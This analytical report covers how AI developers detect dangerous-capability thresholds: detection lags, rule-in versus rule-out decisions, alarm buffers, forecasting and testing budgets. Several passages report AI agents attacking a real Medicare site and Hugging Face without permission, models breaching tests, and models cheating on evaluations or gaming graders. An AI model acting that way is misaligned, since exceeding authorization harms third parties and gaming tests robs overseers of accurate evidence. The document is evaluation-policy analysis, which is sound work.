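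| Incident | When it began | When the developer found out | When the public found out | Delay until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June | August | September | 2 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April | Between April and July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July | 5 days |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between 32 and 91 days to discover the event, depending on the exact dates, and up to 60 more to disclose it. Discovery probably accounted for more of the delay than disclosure. Routine monitoring of use could shorten the time to discovery, but the time to disclosure depends on the company's decision to publish.

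Hugging Face announced the attack on itself four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. A victim that watches its systems closely can therefore notice an attack before the developer does. On the day it realized this, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its agents used for training.

Known incidents probably make discovery look faster than it is, because the incidents that take longest to discover are still unknown. Suppose three incidents happen at the end of every month from January to September, and people discover one after a month, one after four months and one after ten. The average delay is five months. By the end of September, people would have discovered eight of the one-month cases, five of the four-month cases and none of the ten-month cases. The average delay among the known incidents would be just over two months.

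The Medicare case seems to show a known ability in a new setting. METR's task suite already included security competitions, so testers knew agents could look for weaknesses in computer systems. The new information was that agents would do this to a real government site without permission, which concerns their behavior and OpenAI's controls more than their skill.

Anthropic's breaches are harder to classify because they involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. What Mythos 5 did confirmed the hacking ability that Anthropic had reported in April for its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, but against targets not built for a test. The April report did not establish that Opus 4.7 had the same ability, so the breaches may have revealed more about that model. Finding out would require comparing what Opus 4.7 did in the breaches with its earlier results on tests of similar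 difficulty.

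## Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

Once test scores, workplace records or incident reports are available, somebody still has to decide whether they show that a model has crossed a threshold. A threshold describes what a model could do in the world, such as automating attacks on well-defended networks. Each test measures only part of that ability, and the tests seldom all agree. The decision also involves several people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

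Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longest when the model is close to it. Models far from the threshold are easier to judge because they fail or pass nearly every relevant test. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that the company needs more time to determine a model's status as the model approaches a threshold. A developer therefore needs a rule for what to do while it is still unsure.

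### Two rules and their errors

A developer using a rule-in approach applies safeguards when tests show that the model has the ability, while one using a rule-out approach applies them unless tests show that the model lacks it.

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, and the test's estimates have a standard error of one doubling, which is about as imprecise as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If both accept a 5% risk of error at the threshold, a rule-in developer acts only on an estimate above about 500 hours, while a rule-out developer acts on any estimate above about 51 hours.

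| True time horizon | Chance that the rule-in developer acts | Chance that the rule-out developer acts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | almost 0% | 9% |
| 40 hours | almost 0% | 36% |
| 80 hours | 0.4% | 74% |
| 160 hours (the threshold) | 5% | 95% |
| 320 hours | 26% | 99.6% |
| 640 hours | 64% | almost 100% |

A developer that acts only when a test rules the capability in misses about three out of four models at twice the threshold. A developer that acts unless a test rules the capability out raises a false alarm for about three out of four models at half the threshold. If horizons double every four months, the rule-in developer reaches a 50% chance of acting six and a half months after the crossing, and the rule-out developer reaches it six and a half months before. Halving the test's error would halve both of these gaps, so the choice of rule matters most when tests are poor.

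The better rule depends on what each error costs. If a false alarm costs *C*, a missed crossing costs *M*, and the developer thinks the model has crossed with probability *p*, acting is the cheaper choice when

p > C / (C + M)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above 10%. Waiting for 95% confidence makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed crossing, which few people would claim about help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may deliberately include too many models in detailed testing, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running extra tests. That reasoning is weaker for safeguards, which cost much more than a few days of testing.

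### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 clearly did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some test tasks related to this threshold. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

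Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that the model could give significant help, although none of this evidence established that it could. The company continued its evaluation after release and reserved the right to return to the weaker protections. The same tests on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 showed more modest gains that did not approach the threshold.

Anthropic could act at once because it had already decided to put the stricter protections on its next top model, whether or not tests showed a need for them. It made that decision after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was below the threshold but did better than earlier models on the relevant tasks.

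### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI's framework has two levels in each area of risk. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI rated the model below High but expected to cross the threshold "in the near future".

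About three months later, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on each. If a model falls short of any threshold, it lacks a necessary skill and OpenAI can rule out High.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
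|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional hacking puzzles | about the same | about the same |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Complete attacks | Cyber Range, on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three evaluations. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for High, but the two models differed by only about three of 102 runs on CVE-Bench, which has 34 challenges run three times each. The larger change was on the Cyber Range, where one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. This lenient standard suits a test meant to rule out a capability, because failing all 16 attempts is stronger evidence that the model lacks it.

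Passing did not prove that the model had reached the High threshold. The simulated networks had no defenders who might have noticed and stopped an attack, and the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, its test of multi-stage operations. OpenAI called the classification a precaution and acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, which overstated the result, since the company had only failed to rule out that level of capability.

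### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary internal tests (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

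OpenAI declared the Critical level on 1 September, 25 days later. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the additional evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. But Astra might have seen those flaws in training. In one task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that.

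OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

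This evidence is much stronger than what OpenAI had in February for the High threshold, but the decision still took judgment. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover one browser and one operating system. Experts have to judge whether those two are representative enough, because no score can settle it.

The consequences of "cannot rule out" also differed between the two cases. In February, OpenAI applied its full set of High safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, development of a Critical model must halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused part of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. By the time it declared the level, it considered its safeguards sufficient for release. The framework's summary of the thresholds doesn't make clear whether an unresolved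 suspicion should trigger the halt. A developer that reads the halt as applying only to a confirmed crossing has an incentive to delay confirmation.

For Critical biology, however, OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached the provisional warning levels. Of the four tests, Astra came closest on predicting which altered viral shells would assemble properly. It scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, against a warning level of 0.600. But OpenAI based these levels largely on internal discussion and expert opinion, including a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the levels, and expects to change them. OpenAI also retired two older tests, one partly because a variable name in the test environment had given some earlier versions of the model a hint about the answer.

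### How far below the threshold to set the alarm

A developer can also set an alarm below the threshold so that it acts early. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies to adapt, includes "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as hazardous ones. The distance between the alarm and the threshold is the safety buffer, and the length of the delays determines its size.

As before, *T* is the time between tests and *s* the time needed to run and check one. Let *a* be the time needed to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, the developer's best model passes the alarm level just after a test. The developer then waits *T* for the next test, *s* for the result and *a* for the safeguards, while ability keeps growing at a rate *g*. For the safeguards to be ready at the threshold, the buffer has to be at least

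B = g × (T + s + a)

On an index that rises 14 points a year, six months of total delay requires a buffer of 7 points. A time horizon grows by doublings, one every *D* months, so *g* = 1/*D* doublings a month. For a threshold of *H* hours, the alarm belongs at

A = H / 2^((T + s + a)/D)

With tests every three months, one month to run and check them, and two months to respond, the total delay is six months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it can go through one and a half doublings in that time, which is 2.8-fold growth. For a threshold of 160 hours, the alarm should therefore be set at 160/2.8, or about 57 hours.

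That figure assumes that the growth rate is known and that the test result reflects the model's full ability. If better elicitation could multiply the measured horizon by *e*, the developer also has to divide the alarm level by *e*.

| Doubling time | Elicitation could add | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | nothing | 88 hours |
| 4 months | nothing | 57 hours |
| 3 months | nothing | 40 hours |
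| 4 months | a factor of 2 | 28 hours |
| 3 months | a factor of 2 | 20 hours |

A cautious developer who allows for both faster growth and a twofold elicitation gap would set the alarm at an eighth of the threshold, and would also need tests that work at that level. Until November 2026, METR's suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not reliably show that a model had reached even a 20-hour alarm.

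If growth turns out slower than feared, a cautious alarm leads the developer to prepare safeguards earlier than necessary. Suppose the developer sets the alarm at 40 hours, but horizons double every seven months. The model's horizon then takes 14 months to grow from 40 hours to 160, and the safeguards are ready at least eight months before they are needed.

Preparing safeguards in advance, as Anthropic did for Opus 4, reduces this problem. OpenAI says its February cybersecurity safeguards took months of work. If a developer finishes such work beforehand and can switch the safeguards on at once, *a* falls to zero, the total delay in the example falls to four months, and the alarm can be set at 80 hours instead of 57.

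### Rules about when to test

The early company frameworks controlled *T* by tying tests to growth in effective compute, which is the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for tests after any increase of more than twofold. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods.

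Epoch AI's estimates let us convert these multiples into time. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

| Increase in effective compute | Time to reach it | Growth in time horizon at 4 months a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 2.9 times |
| 6-fold | 8 months | 4.0 times |

The calendar limits were therefore often the stricter part of the rule. In the 160-hour example, testing every six months instead of every three would lower the alarm from 57 hours to 34.

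Compute triggers can also miss large improvements in a model. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that advances in reasoning can bring out new abilities with less additional training than before, so a model can improve a lot without reaching the next multiple. The 2025 framework relies on quick tests that can keep up with frequent releases, plus occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests still work. OpenAI measures the tracked abilities during development and for each deployment the framework covers.

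This ties testing to the developer's decisions instead of a fixed interval, so *T* becomes the time between those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, closes part of the gap by requiring a safety review before a model enters research use, internal use or public release. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers across the industry may set in advance a performance gain or a time period that triggers a full assessment, however far the model seems to be from a threshold. It gives no common figure for either. METR (2025) includes estimated timelines to higher risk tiers in a template framework, which would give a developer the growth rate it needs to calculate a buffer.

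### The argument for acting before proof

The argument for rule-out starts from the premise that a model has usually been past the threshold for a while by the time a developer has proof. This premise is well supported, although the length of the detection lag varies.

If a developer waits for proof that a threshold has been crossed before it starts building new safeguards, the time needed to build them adds to the delay. The added delay is much shorter for safeguards that the developer already has and only needs to switch on.

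The argument also assumes that a missed crossing is much worse than a false alarm. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even a small chance of harm on that scale can outweigh months of inconvenience. But the comparison should count only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, which is smaller if attackers could get the same help from another company's model.

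A developer can undo a precaution more easily than a disaster. Anthropic explicitly kept open the option of removing the ASL-3 safeguards from Opus 4. However, a company that lifts safeguards may look reckless even if its tests justify it, so precautions may outlast the uncertainty that led to them.

If all four premises hold, a developer should act once it can't rule out that the threshold has been crossed. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* states the general idea that companies need to track and evaluate risks "long before they become problems".

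One objection is that repeated alarms lose credibility. If a developer acts whenever the probability reaches 10%, and most cases are close to that figure, about nine alarms in ten will be false. A label also becomes uninformative when every new model gets it, and by February 2026 OpenAI was already treating all its recent models as High in biology. Developers can limit the damage by distinguishing suspicions from findings, as OpenAI did with its two announcements about Astra. Altman's remark about GPT-5.3-Codex blurred that distinction. Developers can also publish the outcome when a precaution turns out to have been unnecessary.

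Safeguards also burden users and researchers from the first day. Astra's can slow or stop legitimate tasks, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this includes work unrelated to cybersecurity. Security teams that wanted to use the model's most advanced skills for defense had to wait while a small group of testers got access first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, though partly because of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 filters to add only moderate computing overhead and wrongly block few requests, because they covered a narrow range of topics.

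Safeguards have drawbacks whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, which is a good reason to match the response to the probability of a crossing instead of applying every measure at once. If a crossing without safeguards would do 100 units of harm, a measure that fully prevents the harm but has drawbacks equal to 1 unit is worth taking at any probability above 1%. An equally effective measure with drawbacks equal to 20 units is worth taking only above 20%. A developer could reasonably isolate and monitor a model on the first suspicion and restrict customers only after further tests.

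The objection about vague thresholds is harder to answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and raises the concern that AI could greatly help human attackers before it automates anything. The version published by AI Lab Watch adds that the framework doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Vague wording delays a rule-in developer, who can always say that the ability is still unproven, as the dispute over "dramatic acceleration" at Anthropic showed. It should push a rule-out developer to act sooner, since an unclear threshold is hard to rule out. But that developer also decides what counts as ruling out, so it can use the vagueness to avoid acting.

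According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the next safety level, ASL-4, along with tests that would warn of it, before training an ASL-3 model. When it released Opus 4, its policy had general ability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic answered that the 2023 version was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its board has to approve any change. The company still announced that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 protections, but outsiders had no fixed standard for checking that claim because the warning tests had not been set in advance.

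## Testing earlier and more cheaply

Developers can set warning tests in advance only if they have the resources to build them before a model is ready. Four methods could make testing earlier or cheaper: testing checkpoints during training, using short tests in place of long ones, forecasting scores, and having AI do some of the evaluators' work.

### Checkpoints

Testing checkpoints during training shortens the wait between an ability appearing and the first test that could show it. Suppose pretraining takes seven months, post-training takes one, and the model has an ability after the fifth month. A developer that tests only the finished model can't find out until at least three months later. If it tests a checkpoint every month and each test takes two weeks, it could find out within a month and a half.

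That saving depends on a test that works on a half-trained model. A pretrained model mostly continues text, so testers can measure its perplexity, or show it several solved questions and see whether it answers the next one correctly. Tool use is much harder to test because the model hasn't yet learned to use tools or to keep working until a task is done. A mid-run checkpoint also tends to score below its potential because the training updates are still large. To get a better estimate, the developer can copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly with shrinking updates, and add a short round of post-training, but this takes time and still falls short of full post-training.

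There is little public evidence on how well early versions predict final ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two unreleased models in METR's chart of Anthropic's index scores share dates with public models, and guessed that each pair are checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. If so, testing either version would have given almost the same result. But Anthropic's staff could presumably already use both versions, which would mean most of the training was over, so the comparison is little evidence of how well a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining would predict the final model.

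The main danger of early testing is false reassurance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the finished model will cross a threshold, and its checkpoint test never gives a false alarm. If the test catches 80% of the models that will later cross, a clean result lowers the chance to 8%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still 26%.

Developers can better predict a finished model's score by comparing a checkpoint with the previous model at the same stage of training. If the old model scored 10% halfway through training and 50% at the end, a new model that scores 25% halfway will probably finish above 50%. This works only if the later training is much the same for both models. A developer that had just started training models to reason at length, for example, would have underestimated the finished model.

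### Short tests in place of long ones

A short test takes less time to build, run and check, so a developer can also test more often. The usual way to choose its tasks is with an item-response model, in which the chance of success depends on the difference between an AI model's ability and a task's difficulty. METR's time-horizon curve is a model of this type, with difficulty measured as the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task.

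Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 2, 8 or 32 hours, and the tester considers these equally likely. If the steepness *β* is 1, a model with horizon *h* passes a task of *t* hours with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*), so the chance of passing an eight-hour task is 20%, 50% or 80%, respectively. After each result, the tester multiplies each horizon's probability by the chance of that result under that horizon, then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100%.

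| Result | Chance of a 2-hour horizon | Chance of an 8-hour horizon | Chance of a 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Passes an 8-hour task | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| Then fails a 32-hour task | 19% | 40% | 40% |
| Then passes a 16-hour task | 5% | 32% | 63% |

In an adaptive test, the tester uses each result to choose the next task, as in the table. If the tester had started with a one-hour task instead, a pass would have raised the chance of a 32-hour horizon only from 33% to 38%, because a model with any of the three candidate horizons would usually pass it. An adaptive test needs fewer runs because it skips such tasks.

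The calculation changes if long tasks also cost more. One result on a task of length *t* carries information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. If cost is proportional to *t*, the information per dollar is proportional to

h / (h + t)²

Shorter tasks always give more information per dollar. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, a dollar spent on two-hour tasks buys about three times as much information as a dollar spent on 16-hour tasks, if the logistic curve is exactly right.

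Small errors in the tasks can undo this advantage. If 5% of the tasks reject correct answers, the model passes 84% of the two-hour tasks instead of 89%, and the tester estimates its horizon at 11 hours. The same fault in 16-hour tasks lowers the estimate only to 14.5 hours. The two-hour tasks give an estimate with less sampling error but a larger bias, which more runs won't remove.

A more basic problem is that success on a long project depends on recovering from mistakes as well as getting each step right. Suppose a project has 32 steps and any unrepaired mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and repairs none of its mistakes will succeed 19% of the time. A model that makes mistakes equally often but notices and repairs half of them will succeed 44% of the time. A test of single steps can't distinguish the two models unless it also measures how they recover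 from mistakes.

Long real projects also have features that short test tasks leave out. According to the list Witkin quotes from METR's original paper, none of the tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Testers may not be able to correct for this with a fixed ratio between short-test scores and real work, because the ratio may change. Naam argues that the gap between benchmark-based forecasts and companies' records of real work keeps widening.

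Developers may also train on the kind of task that the short test uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could inflate its model's measured horizon unintentionally. Scores on the short tasks would then rise faster than ability on the long ones, and testers would declare a milestone too early. Testers usually guard against this by running a few full-length tasks on some models to check that short-task scores still predict long-task performance. If models differ in how well they recover from mistakes, testers have to repeat the check when training methods change.

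### Forecasting scores before the model exists

A good forecast can start the response before the ability appears, which gives a developer time to build safeguards.

One method extrapolates from smaller models. A developer trains several with the same recipe and increasing amounts of computing, *C*, and fits a curve to their prediction error on text:

L = E + k C^(−α)

*E* is the error that no amount of computing removes, and *k* and *α* come from the fit. If the error above *E* halves with each tenfold increase in computing, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, the developer would expect 0.1 after the next increase.

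The hard part, though, is converting prediction error on text into a forecast of what a model can do. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task 3% of the time. That rises to 11% at 80% per step, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. The smallest models complete almost no tasks, so a developer can't extrapolate a trend from their task scores. The developer can extrapolate from scores on single steps, but a small error in that forecast becomes a large error for the whole task. If the developer forecasts 90% per step and the true rate is 93%, the model completes 48% of tasks instead of the predicted 35%.

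The other method extrapolates from earlier releases, and published time horizons allow a rough check of its errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025. The long-run doubling time of seven months implied a best horizon of about 3.2 hours a year later. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so this forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7. The three-month doubling time from 2024 data alone implied 16 hours, too high by a factor of only 1.3. METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 includes the second forecast but not the first.

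A forecast over a shorter period at the slower pace was more accurate, though still too low. Bengio and colleagues cite a rise in the best horizon from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. Doubling every seven months would have given 80 minutes. The three-month doubling time turned out to be more accurate, but a careful forecaster in early 2025 had good reason to prefer the seven-month one, because it was based on six years of models, while there were very few models behind the three-month one.

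Forecasts are weakest when developers change their methods, because the old data contain no information about the new methods. Bengio and colleagues write that the gains from reasoning models in 2025 came largely without larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% that year. A forecaster who used only training compute would have predicted little change.

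The same problem affects forecasts from one kind of test to another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an older example. In 2013, someone might have used the existing trend to forecast speech recognition scores for 2015, but that trend would not have shown that reading comprehension would improve quickly after 2016. Forecasters also can't extrapolate scores on a test that doesn't exist yet.

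A forecast may be too slow by one measure and too fast by another. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI speeding up its own development. METR found a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which thezvi puts several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But Naam finds that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success in the company's own work grew much more slowly than the scenario implies. Anyone who uses a forecast to decide when to prepare for a threshold therefore has to choose the measure that matters for that threshold.

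Forecasts of the time horizon can be wrong by a factor of two to four within a year, so they are more useful for scheduling a test earlier than for replacing one. A developer can start preparing when a forecast puts a model near a threshold, but still has to test if the forecast puts it far below, particularly after a change of method. METR (2025) planned to combine extrapolation with capability tests and information from developers in regular risk assessments of whole companies.

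### Having AI build, run and check the tests

Automation could shorten nearly every stage of testing, but the evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

Designing a worthwhile test seems to be the hardest part to hand over to AI. In METR's November 2026 trial, its researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. That account is second-hand, and "useful" could mean anything from ready to run to containing one good idea. The strength of the result also depends on how many designs the researchers scored. With no successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, while with none in 30 the limit is about 10%. Kinniment and colleagues say their update covers public models, so stronger unreleased ones might do better.

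The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. OpenAI's records fit this pattern. According to TechRadar, between August and October 2026 its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. They still had trouble planning experiments and judging research. But OpenAI reported that coding agents had cut the time to try out experimental tools from several days to one day.

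An evaluator could therefore keep the design work and hand much of the programming to AI agents. Suppose a test takes five months to build, 60% of that time is programming, and agents make the programming three times as fast. The test would then take three months to build. Even if the programming took no time, the other two months of work would remain.

Estimating how long a task takes people is another candidate, since human baselines are expensive. METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind each record and estimated the hours of human work. Its estimates for whole contributions agreed closely with its estimates for their separate parts, but only weakly with two contributors' recollections of the time they spent on six of their own records. In total,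 the model's estimates were 37% too low. In one case it estimated about 7 hours for work that had taken 40, mostly because the reading and failed experiments had left no trace in the code.

METR corrected for this by multiplying the hours by 1.58, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.62. If evaluators used uncorrected estimates like these as task lengths, every horizon would be too short by the same factor. If horizons double every four months, evaluators would then recognize each milestone about two and a half months late, with an interval from less than two weeks to more than five months.

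Transcript review is more promising. METR's automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. For example, if 20 of 400 runs involved cheating, and an AI reviewer caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, people would have to read 37 transcripts instead of 400, though two cheating runs would be missed.

The evaluators wouldn't know that the reviewer had missed only two cases. If they read 40 of the 363 unflagged transcripts and found no cheating, they could say with 95% confidence only that the rate among the unflagged transcripts was below about 7%, which would still allow up to about 26 missed cases. Showing that the reviewer misses very little takes much of the reading it was supposed to save. Evaluators can reduce this reading by planting known examples of cheating and counting how many the reviewer finds, although real cheating may be harder to spot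 than the planted kind.

The model under test may also learn to produce work that automated graders rate highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi says he thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this, and that the result may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but METR's trial gives a separate reason for caution, since models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI graders may be least reliable on work that calls for judgment, which existing tests also measure worst.

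### The expenditure horizon

METR used the speedrun to try out the expenditure horizon, a measure that models can't max out as they do ordinary benchmarks. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. Runs are scored by the amount of improvement rather than as a pass or fail, so each run gives METR more information and it needs fewer runs to tell two models apart. The expenditure horizon also includes the cost of experiments, which a time horizon leaves out.

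Calculating it requires two curves. For the human curve, METR combined its interviews and the AI estimates to estimate that each 1% cut in training time takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. For the agent curve, METR started six models from a March 2026 record, which trained the small model in 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. It then took every solution presented as an improvement and reran it at least 40 times to remove lucky results.

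If *A*(*x*) is the percentage improvement an agent has made after spending *x* dollars, the horizon is the value of *x* at which

A(x) = x / 2,500

Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, meaning that after spending that much it had improved the program by about 1.3%, as much as a person would have for the same money. By the end of the run its improvement had reached 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would have produced 4%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. The six models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which METR considers small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human labor behind the speedrun's records.

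The dollar figures depend heavily on the price of human progress, which METR calls highly uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models changes at the lowest price. The $14,400 figure also exceeds what METR allowed for a run, so it relies on extrapolating the agent's curve. A threshold set in dollars would change with the estimate of human cost, although the amount of improvement an agent finds is easier to compare between models.

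Some of that improvement may not be worth having. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be fit to merge into the project, and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Other changes exploited the exact target that ended the contest. The setup may also have held the agents back, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons much, because the agents mainly ran out of good ideas.

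The method suits few problems. In an earlier note, METR (2026) explained that public contests are most informative when the task resembles real AI research, many people have contributed, and agents can compete under comparable conditions. Progress also has to be fairly steady and take few resources to check. The result is hard to interpret if a developer has trained its model on the contest, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains on this contest. When METR started agents from an older record, it found that their training data had contained later solutions.

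The measure covers only agents working alone, although most AI research combines people and AI. Its results can also arrive late, like those of any other measure. The Decoder notes that METR's study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

An expenditure horizon has no top score, but it stops working once agents no longer run out of improvements sooner than people do, because the two curves then never cross. METR points out that if this happened across frontier AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated. Evaluators could instead compare the cost of each further 1% improvement directly.

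Redwood Research calculates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon, meaning tasks they can finish about half the time, for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. This doesn't contradict the speedrun results, because the speedrun has no endpoint and an agent can keep spending money after it runs out of ideas.

### Dividing a fixed budget

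If model runs cost about 3% as much as human work, most of a testing budget goes into writing tasks and timing people. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a 32-hour task costs $4,800, while a model's run would cost about $144. The main decision is therefore which tasks to build, especially how many should be near the current frontier and how many far beyond it.

Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the frontier, which keep the estimate of current ability accurate, with harder tests, which limit how late the tester notices that a system has crossed a capability threshold. In one of their examples without this balance, the threshold lies beyond the level where test sensitivity drops to 0.1, and the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises above 80%.

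A simple calculation with their detection formula shows the trade-offs between the choices. Suppose a developer has one threshold at the current frontier and another two doublings above it. Spending the whole budget on either threshold gives a sensitivity of 3 across the first doubling past it, if harder tests cost the same as easier ones. The last column assumes that harder tests cost four times as much, which is realistic if people have to spend four times as long on each task. Each percentage is the chance that the developer has detected a crossing by the time the model is one doubling past that threshold.

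| Share of budget for near tests | Near threshold | Far threshold, same cost | Far threshold, four times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 78% | 78% | 31% |
| 20% | 45% | 91% | 45% |
| 0% | 0% | 95% | 53% |

If tests for the near and far thresholds cost the same, splitting the budget evenly works well. If the far tests cost four times as much, the developer has to spend 80% of the budget on them to make the two chances equal, and both chances are then below one half. Most developers would reasonably cover the near threshold first, since a model may cross it within weeks, and look for cheaper ways to cover the far one.

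But they can't put off the far tests for long. If horizons double every four months, they will quadruple in the eight months it may take to build a set of tasks. To stay useful for another eight months, the set has to reach 16 times today's horizon. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, that means tasks of 160 to 640 hours. Timing one person on a 640-hour task would cost $96,000.

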